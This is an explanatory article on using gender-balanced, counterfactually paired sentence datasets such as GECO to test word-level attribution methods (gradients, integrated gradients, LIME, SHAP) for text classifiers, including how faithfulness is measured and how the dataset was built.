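# Gender-balanced and counterfactually paired text datasets for testing explanations of text classifiers

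## What is a word-level explanation, and why is it hard to check?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Modern classifiers are neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers why a particular text got its label. Researchers have therefore developed methods that give each input word a number meant to show how much it mattered to the output. This list of numbers is called a feature attribution. Gender-balanced and counterfactually paired text datasets are designed to test these methods. They contain versions of the same sentence that differ only in a few known words, such as "he" and "she", so a tester knows beforehand which words a good attribution should highlight.

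Attribution methods need testing because they disagree. Suppose a very simple classifier labels the review "a truly moving film" positive. Of two standard methods, gradient times input can rank "film" first, while SHAP ranks "moving" first and "film" third. Real classifiers produce worse cases. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) ran four methods on one sentence from a set of film reviews. One method gave the word "eastwood" the highest score, two gave it the lowest, and the fourth gave it a middling score. A developer who suspects that the classifier associates certain names with good reviews can't tell from these scores whether it does.

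### From words to numbers

To turn text into numbers that a neural network can use, software first splits it into tokens. A common word is usually one token, while a rare word is split into several sub-words. Each token then gets an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it and that training adjusts along with the rest of the network. Many attribution methods assign scores to tokens or even to single entries of embeddings, so anyone who wants one score per word has to combine these scores.

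Most experiments on gender-balanced data use BERT, a network that Devlin, Chang and colleagues introduced in *BERT* (2018). It is small and old by today's standards, with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. Its smaller version has twelve layers, 768 numbers per token and 110 million parameters (the adjustable numbers). Each layer recomputes every token's list of numbers using the lists of all the other tokens, on both sides. By the last layer, the position that started out as "film" carries information from the whole sentence, which is one reason nobody can simply look up what the word contributed.

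Developers train BERT in two stages, pre-training and fine-tuning. Pre-training uses 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia and 800 million words of books. The training software picks 15% of the tokens at random, replaces most of them with a mask symbol, and adjusts the network until it predicts the original tokens well. In fine-tuning, the developer turns the network into a classifier by adding one output layer and continuing training on labelled examples. This stage is quick. Devlin and colleagues report that any of their results can be reproduced in an hour or less on a single Cloud TPU, a machine that Google rents out. Fine-tuning starts from the associations the network learned in pre-training, including associations between particular words and men or women.

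### Five ways to score a word

The simplest method is the gradient, the rate at which the classifier's score changes when a token's embedding changes by a tiny amount. An embedding of 768 numbers gives 768 rates, which the method must reduce to one number, for instance by taking the length of the vector they form. A length is never negative, so this variant cannot show that a word counts against the label. Gradient times input multiplies each rate by the matching entry of the embedding and adds the products, so its result can be negative. This difference in sign may partly explain the results for "eastwood", which got its highest rank from the method that takes lengths.

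Gradients have a known blind spot. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate it with the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). Between x = 0 and x = 2 the output climbs from 0 to 1, but it stops climbing at x = 1. At x = 2 the gradient is therefore zero, and x gets no credit for a change that it plainly caused. Their remedy, integrated gradients, needs a neutral baseline input x′, which for text can be a row of all-zero embeddings. The method follows a straight line from the baseline to the real input and accumulates the gradients along the way:

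IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the classifier's score, xᵢ is one entry of the input, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second half, so the integral is ½. The attribution is therefore 2 × ½ = 1, which is the whole change in F. The attributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′).

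*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which needs no access to the network's internals. LIME makes many copies of the text with random words removed, records the classifier's output on each, and fits a linear model to predict that output based on which words remain. Copies closer to the original count for more in the fit. Each word's weight in the linear model is its attribution.

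SHAP borrows from game theory a rule for dividing a joint payoff among players, the Shapley value. In the version that Lundberg and Lee (2017) set out in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the words are the players and the classifier's score is the payoff. Reveal the words one at a time, in every possible order, note how far the score moves when word i arrives, and take the average:

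φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of words that leaves out word i. Here n is the number of words, and v(S) is the expected score when only the words in S are known. A twenty-word sentence has more than half a million such sets for each word, so in practice the software estimates the sum from a sample of them.

A linear classifier hides nothing, which makes it a good place to see where the disagreements come from. Suppose the classifier's vocabulary has just four words. It adds up a weight for each word present, subtracts 1.0, and outputs "positive" if the result is above zero. The numbers are invented:

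| Word | Weight | Share of reviews containing it | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.1 | 90% | 0.01 |
| truly | 0.3 | 10% | 0.27 |
| moving | 0.8 | 5% | 0.76 |
| film | 1.0 | 80% | 0.20 |

"A truly moving film" scores 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.8 + 1.0 − 1.0 = 1.2, so the label is positive. The gradient for each word is its weight. Each word present has an input of 1, so gradient times input also equals the weight, as does integrated gradients with an empty review as the baseline. All three methods therefore rank "film" first. SHAP ranks "moving" above "film". Lundberg and Lee show that, for a linear model whose words occur independently, a word's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its input and that input's average. This gives 1.0 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.20 for "film" and 0.8 × (1 − 0.05) = 0.76 for "moving". The SHAP values for all the words add up to 1.24, the difference between this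 review's score and the average review's score of −0.04.

Neither ranking is wrong. Gradient times input compares the review with an empty one, while SHAP compares it with an average one, which probably also contains "film". It is harder to choose between methods when inputs interact. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of 0 and 0 and an input of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input with value 1, because that input sets the minimum at every point on the straight line from the baseline. The Shapley value splits the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result somewhat subjective.

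Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey such methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that none is free of assumptions. They also cite an earlier comparison of six methods on four tasks by Krishna and colleagues, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean identical rankings). So a user who tries two tools on the same prediction has a fair chance of getting noticeably different heat maps.

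### Words that people highlight

Most users want an attribution to be faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast this with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either property without the other. They think the dangerous combination is plausible but unfaithful. For example, a judge might see a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with sensible-looking reasons that had nothing to do with the prediction.

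An obvious way to check an attribution is to compare it with the words a person would point to. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) assembled seven datasets for this purpose, including film reviews, reading-comprehension questions and reports of clinical trials. In each, people had marked the snippets, called rationales, that support the label. Where several people marked the same documents, their agreement was good, so human rationales are a fairly stable target. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.62 to 0.85.

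Human rationales are the wrong target for measuring faithfulness, though. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of unseen posts correctly. LIME's explanation of one prediction highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection with either subject. But "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class, so the word was useful for predicting the class. A person marking evidence of atheism would not highlight it, so a benchmark of human rationales would have penalised LIME for revealing a fault that a developer needs to know about.

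Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people could tell by looking whether an explanation was faithful, they would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Measuring whether explanations make users better at their work doesn't test faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because they would distrust predictions when punctuation was highlighted, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the classifier works.

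### Deleting the words

The other common check leaves people out. If a word really mattered, then deleting it should change the output. DeYoung and colleagues gave two versions of this test the definitions that most later work uses. Write m(x) for the probability that the model assigns to its predicted label on text x, r for the highlighted words, and x∖r for the text without them:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x∖r)

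sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

High comprehensiveness is good because it means the model's confidence drops sharply without the highlighted words. Low sufficiency is also good, because it means the highlighted words alone nearly reproduce the original confidence. If an attribution scores every word, the tester takes the few highest-scoring words as r.

The two kinds of check rank the same methods differently. DeYoung and colleagues compared LIME with attention, the internal weights a network uses to mix information between tokens. Attention agreed better with the human rationales on five of the seven datasets, but LIME scored higher on comprehensiveness, the deletion check, on all seven. On the film reviews, attention scored 0.417 for agreement with people and LIME 0.280, while for comprehensiveness attention scored 0.129 and LIME 0.187. On a set of common-sense questions, random scores agreed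 with people better than LIME did (0.594 against 0.544), although LIME's comprehensiveness was three times theirs.

One problem with this conclusion is that a deletion test compares each word with its absence. In the linear example, deleting "film" lowers the score by 1.0 and deleting "moving" lowers it by only 0.8, so the test ranks "film" first and favors gradient times input over SHAP. But gradient times input makes the same comparison here, so using a deletion test to choose between the two methods presupposes that this comparison is the right one.

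The more familiar problem is that deleting a word produces broken text. Without "moving", the review reads "a truly film", which is ungrammatical and unlike anything in the training data. If the output changes, the cause could be the loss of an important word or the strangeness of the remaining text. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this worry about altered images in 2017, and later work on text supports it. *Robust Infidelity* (2023) measured how masking affects a model's embeddings and found that texts with words removed fall outside the range of normal inputs. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) compared several ways of removing a word, including erasing it and replacing it with a mask symbol. For a version of Google's Gemma model tuned to follow instructions, the resulting texts often counted as out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the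 data the model normally handles, but texts in which a second model had replaced the important words with fluent alternatives did not.

Researchers have tried to fix the test, but each fix has a drawback. One is to mask words instead of deleting them, which *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) considers legitimate only if training included masked text. BERT's pre-training did, but ordinary fine-tuning does not. Another is to retrain the model on the texts with words removed, but *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) notes that the test then no longer concerns the model people actually use. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) adds "soft" versions of both scores, which blank out part of each token's embedding in proportion to its importance. However, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled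 Retained Information* (2026) warns that such a procedure removes different amounts of information for different attribution methods, so comparing them this way may be unfair.

Even if someone fixed all of these problems, the scores could still contradict each other because they reward different things. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this with a model that has four input features and outputs 20 on the full input. Removing a single feature lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1. They compare three attributions on comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity, which is the average squared difference between the change an attribution predicts and the actual change. For comprehensiveness and sufficiency, r is the top two features.

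| Attribution | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution scores best on one criterion. The attribution in the top row reports the four single-feature drops exactly, so its infidelity is zero, but it does worst on the other two scores because the features interact. Removing feature 1 alone lowers the score by 12 points, but features 1 and 2 by themselves produce a score of only 1, because feature 1 does little without the others. Shanklin and colleagues argue that "faithful" is an incomplete specification, and that whoever picks a criterion has to justify it for the intended use. That seems right, and it also means that a good deletion score can't show that an explanation is correct in general. It is also unclear what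 counts as a good score. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) points out that sufficiency serves to rank methods against each other, but a high or low value is vague on its own.

Deletion scores can also miss an explanation method's strong bias toward certain positions in the text. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained BERT on shuffled rows of punctuation marks with random labels, so there was nothing to learn and no position deserved more credit than any other. They recorded where each of six methods placed its top-ranked token and measured how far these positions were from an even spread, on a scale from 0 to 1. The plain gradient scored 0.44 and the other five methods between 0.23 and 0.31. The deletion scores, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, were within 0.03 of zero for all six methods, so a tester who had only those scores would not have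 noticed that the gradient was the most biased. This is a somewhat unfair test of the scores, since deletion can hardly change the output of a model that has learned nothing.

Sundararajan and colleagues reported that no empirical test they could think of separated the effects of altered data, a faulty model and a faulty attribution method, so they argued from axioms instead. Another option is to decide which words determine the label before training the model. A researcher can insert an artificial word into ordinary texts and make the label depend on it, or can take real sentences and change only the words that express the label. Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) did the latter in *GECOBench*, with the male, female and non-binary versions of the sentences in their dataset GECO. With either method, the test texts can stay whole and researchers know which words carry the information about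 the label, though they disagree on whether the classifier uses exactly those words.

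## Why do matched versions of a sentence reveal which words matter?

Researchers first used matched versions of sentences to test systems' predictions, and only later to test explanations. In 2018 Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues released Winogender, and Zhao, Wang and colleagues released WinoBias. Both are English test sets for coreference resolution, the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. A typical item has a person with an occupation, a second person and a pronoun, as in the invented sentence "The mechanic phoned the customer because she had finished the repair." The pronoun refers to the mechanic, and it still would if it were "he". A system that picks the mechanic for "he" and the customer for "she" is relying on a stereotype about mechanics.

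*SweWinogender 2.0*, a Swedish test set modelled on Winogender, groups its items into triples whose members differ only in whether the pronoun is masculine, feminine or gender-neutral. Its "gender parity" measure is the share of triples in which a system gives all three items the same label, so a perfect system's answer never depends on the pronoun. This is a sensible test of fairness, but it's little help in testing an attribution, because the tester still doesn't know which of the other words should be important.

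CrowS-Pairs (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020) covers nine kinds of bias, including gender. Each pair has a more stereotyped and a less stereotyped sentence, and the tester compares the probabilities that a language model assigns to them. The sentences have no class labels, so no word in them can be evidence for a label.

For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2020), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid people to edit film reviews so that a positive review became negative or the reverse, while changing as little as possible. Each edited review is a counterfactual, a text as it might have read if its label had been different, and a training set that includes such texts is counterfactually augmented. The changed words in these pairs decide the label, but each editor chose what to change. One might replace "moving" with "dull", while another might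 add a sentence about the bad ending. The reviews are also labelled for sentiment, so the data can't be used to find out how explanations treat gender.

The versions of a sentence in GECO differ in words that express a protected attribute, as in Winogender, and changing those words changes the label, as in the edited film reviews. A protected attribute is a personal characteristic, such as gender or race, on which law or ethics restricts unequal treatment. For example, Wilming and colleagues label "She loves to spend time with her favorite cat" female, and the label becomes male when "he" and "his" replace the pronouns. The classifier's task is to identify the gender, and the words that express it are marked as the ones a correct explanation may highlight.

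Wilming and colleagues describe this task as an academic problem without an immediate application, but the label of an altered sentence is always known. By contrast, Dhaini and colleagues used COMPAS, a set of records for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. They turned each record into a line of text that includes the word "male" or "female", but they did not make opposite-gender copies. A copy would describe a defendant who never existed, so no one could know whether that defendant reoffended.

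### What makes a word a correct answer

To mark words without asking anyone's opinion, Wilming and colleagues rely on a condition that they call the statistical association property. Write Xⱼ for the j-th input feature, Y for the label and sⱼ for the importance that an attribution method gives to the feature. The method has the property if, for every feature,

sⱼ ≠ 0 ⟹ Xⱼ and Y are statistically dependent.

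Two quantities are independent when, for every value v of the feature and every label y,

P(Xⱼ = v, Y = y) = P(Xⱼ = v) × P(Y = y),

and dependent when this fails for at least one v and y. In plain terms, a word is independent of the label if learning that the word is present leaves the odds of every label where they were. Such a word should get no importance. Since real methods give nearly every token a small score, even the full stop, the definition also has a looser form in which only scores well above zero count.

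A method violates the condition by highlighting a word that is independent of the label, but not by overlooking a word that depends on it. Wilming and colleagues therefore call the dependent words "potentially" important. The right-hand side of the condition refers only to the data, not to the classifier, so this is a different standard from faithfulness. The two can conflict because a model may use a word that is independent of the label, for instance to cancel noise in another input.

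### The counting argument

In ordinary text, finding which words depend on the label requires estimating thousands of word frequencies, many of which will differ between classes by chance. Matched versions remove the need to estimate frequencies for words that stay the same.

Take n base sentences and write each one in K versions, one per class, which gives Kn sentences. Suppose that c of the base sentences contain the word w, and that nobody adds or removes w when writing the versions. Then exactly c sentences in each class contain w. A sentence drawn at random contains w with probability Kc/Kn = c/n and belongs to class k with probability 1/K. Therefore

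P(w, Y = k) = c/(Kn) = (c/n) × (1/K) = P(w) × P(Y = k).

This is the definition of independence. It holds exactly, whatever w is and however strongly people associate it with men or women.

A small invented corpus shows the effect. It starts with three sentences: "She cooked in the kitchen", "She cleaned the kitchen" and "He repaired the car". Writing female, male and non-binary versions of each gives nine sentences. The table shows how many of the nine sentences contain each word.

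| Word | Original: female | Original: male | Matched: female | Matched: male | Matched: non-binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| she | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| he | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| they | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| kitchen | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| car | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| the | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

In the matched corpus, six of the nine sentences contain "kitchen" and three are labelled female. If the word and the label were independent, 6/9 × 3/9 = 2/9 of the sentences would be female and contain "kitchen". That is two sentences, which matches the table. "She" appears in three sentences, so under independence 3/9 × 3/9 = 1/9 of the sentences, or one, would be female and contain it, but there are three. So the label is associated with "she" but not with "kitchen".

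In the original three sentences, "kitchen" is as good a clue to the label as "she". Two thirds of all the sentences are labelled female, compared with every sentence that contains "kitchen". A classifier that ignores pronouns and outputs "female" for "kitchen" and "male" for "car" gets all three right. On the nine matched sentences, the same rule gets only three right, which is what guessing would achieve. An explanation that highlights "kitchen" in "She cleaned the kitchen" therefore satisfies the statistical association property in the original corpus but violates it in the matched one. Whether a word is a correct answer depends on the whole corpus and can't be determined from a single text.

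Wilming and colleagues discuss a harder sentence, "She prepares dinner in the kitchen while he is outside fixing the car." If both pronouns become "she", half of the sentence still fits the stereotype. But the version with "he" in both places also contains "kitchen" and "car", so neither word helps to predict the label. A pre-trained model may still associate kitchens with women, because its pre-training text wasn't balanced in this way.

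The counting argument also applies to the whole unchanged part of a sentence. Let U be a sentence with its changed words blanked out. Each U occurs equally often with every label, so P(Y = k | U) = 1/K, and no classifier that sees only U can beat an accuracy of 1/K on the full set. The unchanged words therefore carry no information about the label, even through their combinations or order. This holds only if the unchanged part is identical in every version. In one of GECO's non-binary versions, "Aunt" becomes "Parent's Sibling", which makes the sentence longer, so its length alone provides a little information about the label.

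### How the balance gets lost

The argument works only if the dataset contains every version of each sentence. Suppose someone deletes the male version of "She cooked in the kitchen" because it sounds awkward. Eight sentences remain, two of them male, so P(male) = 2/8 = 0.25. Five sentences contain "kitchen", and only one of those is male, so P(male | kitchen) = 0.2, which makes the word weak evidence against "male". One deletion would hardly matter in a large corpus, but routinely deleting versions that sound odd would seriously distort these probabilities, because what sounds odd to a reader probably depends on stereotypes too. GECO was filtered to remove sentences that were not well formed, and such filtering preserves the balance only if all versions of a sentence are removed together.

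The versions of a sentence also need to stay together when the data is divided into a training set and a test set. If the female version ends up in one and the male version in the other, neither set is balanced, even though the whole corpus is. The sizes that Wilming and colleagues report are consistent with keeping the versions together. GECO's 3,864 training sentences are three times 1,288, and its 966 test sentences are three times 322, which gives 1,610 base sentences in total.

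Matching can also remove the connection between the label and the words that determine it. Besides GECO, Dhaini and colleagues used pairs that they generated with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The classifier has to decide whether a sentence expresses a stereotype that people associate with the gender it mentions. The sentences in one pair differ only in whether a "woman CFO" or a "man CFO" cut budgets ruthlessly, and one is labeled "yes" and the other "no". Every unchanged word is independent of the label, as the counting argument requires. But if half of the pairs concern stereotypes about women and half concern stereotypes about men, "she" occurs equally often in "yes" and "no" sentences, so it is independent of the label as well. The property would then forbid giving importance to any word, even though the gendered word and the stereotype together determine the label.

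The property fails here because it is defined for one feature at a time. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion leaves out interactions between features, which are common in real applications, but they accept this in exchange for a simple answer that can be checked. In GECO, the label is the gender itself, which should prevent the most serious problems, but one of the dataset's two forms reintroduces interactions.

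### Is "her" a word or a position?

In the all-words set, every gendered word changes with the label, while in the subject-only set, only words that refer to the grammatical subject change. Wilming and colleagues give the example "She touches the heart of her Aunt", which becomes "He touches the heart of his Uncle" in the all-words set and "He touches the heart of his Aunt" in the subject-only set. In the subject-only version, "her" becomes "his" because it refers to the subject, but "Aunt" stays the same because it refers to someone else.

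Dhaini and colleagues give a trickier pair from the subject-only set: "She takes her to a hospital" and "He takes her to a hospital". Here "her" refers to a second person and stays the same, so it isn't a marked word and counts as a wrong answer, even though it can be a correct answer in other sentences.

The counting argument does not cover "her" in this set because it applies only to words that nobody adds or removes. The hospital sentence and "She loves her dog", where the dog belongs to the subject, each have three versions. Among these six sentences, "her" appears in two female, one male and one non-binary sentence, so P(female | her) = 2/4, while P(female) = 1/3. If a feature is a word, then "her" depends on the label throughout the subject-only set, including in "He takes her to a hospital", where it is evidence for the wrong label. The correlations that Wilming and colleagues computed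 between words and labels support this, with pronouns including "his" and "her" among the most strongly correlated words in both sets.

Treating a feature as a position, as the notation X₁, X₂ and so on suggests, works even less well. The third word of "She loves her dog" changes with the label, so the third position depends on the label across the corpus. That would make "her" in the hospital sentence a correct answer again, along with "the" in "She touches the heart of her Aunt".

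A narrower definition does reproduce GECO's marks: a feature is one slot in one base sentence, compared only across that sentence's own versions. In the hospital sentence, the third slot always holds "her", so it gives no information about the label. In the dog sentence, the third slot holds "her", "his" or "their", which fully determines the label. This definition is reasonable, but it better describes how the sentences were made than what a classifier can learn. A classifier learns about "her" from every training sentence that contains the word, and on balance those sentences make "her" a sign of "female".

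Suppose a weak classifier is given "He takes her to a hospital", and "her" pulls its score towards "female". An attribution method that highlights "her" is faithful to the classifier, and the word has a real statistical connection to the label, but GECO's marks would still count the attribution as a mistake. The same problem can arise with a competent classifier, which wouldn't be misled by "her" but needs other unmarked words. For example, the invented sentence "She says he is ill" is female in the subject-only set even though it contains "he". To label it correctly, the classifier has to work out which pronoun is the subject, and "says" helps with that. The word carries information about gender in combination with the pronouns, though not on its own.

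Wilming and colleagues intended the subject-only set to be harder for this reason, and their classifiers were less accurate on it. When they trained only BERT's output layer, BERT labelled 98.7% of test sentences correctly in the all-words set and 90.2% in the subject-only set. Confusion between subjects and other people probably explains part of the gap, though the subject-only set also has fewer informative words to learn from.

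The all-words set has less of this problem, but some of its words can still be marked in one place and unmarked in another. Its non-binary versions use "they" and "their" for one person, but English also uses both words for groups. In "She hopes they will all come home", the "they" is the same in every version. Similarly, "son" and "daughter" become "child" in the non-binary version, while a sentence that originally had "child" keeps it in every version.

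### Verbs that change with "they"

The non-binary versions raise another, purely grammatical difficulty because changing the pronoun can also change the verb. "She thinks" and "He thinks", for example, become "They think". Wilming and colleagues kept only source sentences whose main verb is in the third person singular, so this probably affects most of the corpus, except sentences with verbs such as "did" that stay the same.

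The definition depends on how words are distributed across the labels, not on their meaning, so it can cover a verb like "think". Suppose that one base sentence has "thinks" and no other sentence uses the verb. Then "think" occurs only in the non-binary version, so P(non-binary | think) = 1, compared with a base rate of 1/3. "Thinks" occurs only in the female and male versions, so P(non-binary | thinks) = 0. Both forms therefore depend on the label. A classifier could identify the non-binary sentences from their verbs without using the pronouns, and an attribution that highlighted the verb would be right about the data and possibly about the model. By the statistical association property, the verb belongs among the marked words in all three versions, even though "thinks" only rules out "non-binary" and doesn't help to choose between the other two labels.

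GECO's documentation does not make it entirely clear whether its marks follow this logic. Wilming and colleagues reason that a word without grammatical gender is "therefore not altered" and so carries no information about the label. But they do alter verbs to agree with "they", even though those verbs have no gender. The guide to the data files in their code repository describes only male and female sentences, 2,576 for training and 644 for testing. Its example is "Paul loves his dog", with the marks 1, 0, 1, 0. The 0 for "loves" is correct when there are two classes, because the verb is the same in both, but it would be wrong if there were also a non-binary class.

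Whether the verb counts as a marked word can change a score a lot. For example, an attribution for "They think about the war" might put 50% of its importance on "They", 40% on "think" and 10% on the rest. Then 90% of the importance is in the right place if the verb counts as marked, but only 50% if it doesn't. Anyone who scores explanations on the non-binary versions should therefore first check how the files mark these verbs. A tester can also avoid the question by using only the male and female versions, or by putting the sentences into the past tense, where verbs like "thought" don't change with the subject, though "was" still becomes "were".

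### When one marked word is enough

In "She loves to spend time with her favorite cat", "she" and "her" carry the same information about gender. One classifier could use only "he", "she" or "they", and another only "his", "her" or "their". Both would always be right on this sentence and its matched versions, but a faithful explanation would put all the importance on "she" for the first classifier and on "her" for the second.

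Wilming and colleagues treat an explanation that highlights only some of the marked words as just as correct as one that highlights all of them, and they score explanations by the total share of importance that falls on marked words. A faithful method therefore doesn't lose points when the classifier ignores a redundant word. But a method can also assign importance to "her" when the classifier used only "she" and still get a perfect score. Even a fixed list of pronouns, applied without any information from the classifier, would score well.

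To find out which of the two words a classifier uses, a tester has to change one at a time, so that they no longer match. "She loves to spend time with his favorite cat" is grammatical, and the two imaginary classifiers would label it differently.

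## How is such a dataset built, step by step?

To build GECO, Wilming and colleagues needed sentences about people, so that there was a gender to change. On 17 March 2022 they took the list of the 100 most popular books on Project Gutenberg, an online archive of out-of-copyright books, used Google to find each book's Wikipedia article, and kept only the text about the plot. They say they used Wikipedia to comply with the books' licensing, which is puzzling because they also write that the Gutenberg titles are in the public domain. Plot summaries are also easier to work with than novels, because they contain little dialogue and are rarely in the first person, and most are in the present tense.

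### From 19,500 sentences to 1,610

The articles yielded over 5,000 paragraphs. spaCy, a free software library that splits text into sentences and labels each word's grammatical role, turned these into more than 19,500 candidate sentences. Automatic filters then kept only sentences that had a main verb in the third person singular, contained no more than 30 tokens and ended with a full stop. They also removed sentences whose subject was "it".

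As a side effect, the verb filter removes sentences about groups such as "the sisters" or "the crew members", so each remaining sentence has one person as its subject, with one gender to change. It also removes sentences whose main subject is already "they", which would be hard to tell apart from the non-binary versions.

Software could not decide reliably whether a subject was human, so people did much of this work. Wilming and colleagues compiled lists of the names, pronouns and common nouns that appeared as subjects, and went through them by hand. They removed the names of authors and of scholars who had written about the books. They also dropped most names that occurred only once, since these seldom belonged to characters. Finally, they read the remaining sentences in a viewer that highlighted the subject and main verb, and threw out duplicates, fragments, chapter headings and citations.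 These invented candidates show how the filters work:

| Candidate sentence | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| She inherits the house from her uncle. | keep | one human subject, singular verb |
| The sisters move to London. | drop | plural verb |
| It rains throughout the voyage. | drop | subject is "it" |
| The storm destroys the ship. | drop | subject is not human |
| Smith argues that the heroine is lying. | drop | subject is a scholar, not a character |

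The finished dataset has 1,610 base sentences, about one in twelve of the candidates. How many sentences reached the annotators is less clear. Wilming and colleagues write that the filtering left 4,830 sentences and that they annotated each one, but 4,830 is exactly three times 1,610, so it is probably a count of versions rather than base sentences. If 4,830 base sentences did survive the filters, the paper doesn't explain why two thirds of them are missing from the finished dataset.

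Four annotators worked through the sentences in a custom web interface. All four reviewed every sentence, and they settled disagreements by discussion. Wilming and colleagues did not measure how often the annotators agreed, because they considered the replacements deterministic. Changing "he" to "she" is deterministic, but some other decisions require judgement. In the subject-only set, an annotator has to work out whether "her" refers to the subject or to someone else, which can be hard in plot summaries with two women in them. An agreement rate would have shown users how often the marks depend on such judgements.

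### The replacement rules

The annotators wrote each version according to fixed rules:

| Kind of word | Male | Female | Non-binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject pronoun | he | she | they |
| Possessive | his | her | their |
| Name as subject ("Paul did") | He did | She did | They did |
| Family member | son, father | daughter, mother | child, parent |
| Title | king | queen | monarch |
| Verb after the subject | thinks | thinks | think |

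The rules produce six versions of "She touches the heart of her Aunt", three for each set. The last column lists the words that express the gender of the people mentioned.

| Set | Version | Sentence | Marked words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-only | Female | She touches the heart of her Aunt. | She, her |
| Subject-only | Male | He touches the heart of his Aunt. | He, his |
| Subject-only | Non-binary | They touch the heart of their Aunt. | They, their |
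| All-words | Female | She touches the heart of her Aunt. | She, her, Aunt |
| All-words | Male | He touches the heart of his Uncle. | He, his, Uncle |
| All-words | Non-binary | They touch the heart of their Parent's Sibling. | They, their, Parent's Sibling |

As discussed earlier, it is unclear whether "touch" should be marked. The two female sentences are identical but have different words marked, so highlighting "Aunt" is right in the all-words set and wrong in the subject-only set.

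Two of the published rules don't quite fit this example. Under the rules for the subject-only set, annotators replace only the grammatical subject and leave every other token unchanged. Taken literally, this would give "He touches the heart of her Aunt", in which "her" no longer has anyone to refer to. In the example, the annotators also changed possessives that refer back to the subject, which makes better sense. The rules for the all-words set include the chain "her brother → his sister → their sibling", which swaps the gender of each word. In the other examples, every gendered word in a version takes the same gender, so the female version should have "her sister" and the male version "his brother". The chain is probably a mistake. If the annotators followed it, "brother" would appear in sentences labelled female and would be a poor clue to the label.

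Some neutral forms are clumsy. "Child" and "parent" are ordinary words, but English has no common neutral word for an aunt or uncle, so the dataset uses "Parent's Sibling". Wilming and colleagues describe the versions as aligned token by token, but this two-word phrase breaks the alignment, and anyone who compares attributions by position has to allow for that.

Replacing names with pronouns means annotators don't have to find a female counterpart for "Paul" or decide whether a character called Robin is a man. But some names remain. The example in the code repository of Wilming and colleagues is "Paul loves his dog", which should begin with "He" under these rules, and one of the test sentences for which they display attributions contains the name "Bella". The rule may be newer than these files, or it may apply only to some names.

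### Two classes in 2024, three in 2026

The first release of GECO, in 2024, had only male and female versions of each base sentence. Wilming and colleagues added non-binary versions in their January 2026 article. Both releases have the same number of base sentences, with four fifths used for training and one fifth for testing.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Base sentences | 1,610 | 1,610 |
| Versions of each | 2 | 3 |
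| Sentences in each set | 3,220 | 4,830 |
| For training | 2,576 | 3,864 |
| For testing | 644 | 966 |

The current dataset has two sets of 4,830 sentences, or 9,660 in total. Parts of the newer paper still describe the older data. Its appendix, like the code repository, describes the files as having two classes, with label codes only for female (0) and male (1). The formal definition of the classification task also allows only two labels. Users should therefore count the labels in the downloaded files first, because the same accuracy means less with two classes than with three, as guesses are right more often.

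Each line of a file has four fields: the sentence as a list of words, a matching list of ones and zeros for marked and unmarked words, the label, and the number of the base sentence. The last field lets a program find all versions of a sentence. A researcher who divides the data differently needs this field to keep the versions together.

### Why old plots?

Wilming and colleagues chose classic novels because their plots were likely to follow old gender roles. Although the dataset is meant to be free of gender bias, they argue that neutral sentences would not be a test. Suppose a classifier has learned to associate kitchens with women. "He opens the letter" doesn't mention a kitchen, so the explanation will look fine whether or not the classifier is biased. In "He cooks in the kitchen", the classifier may wrongly rely on "kitchen", and the attribution method may reveal this.

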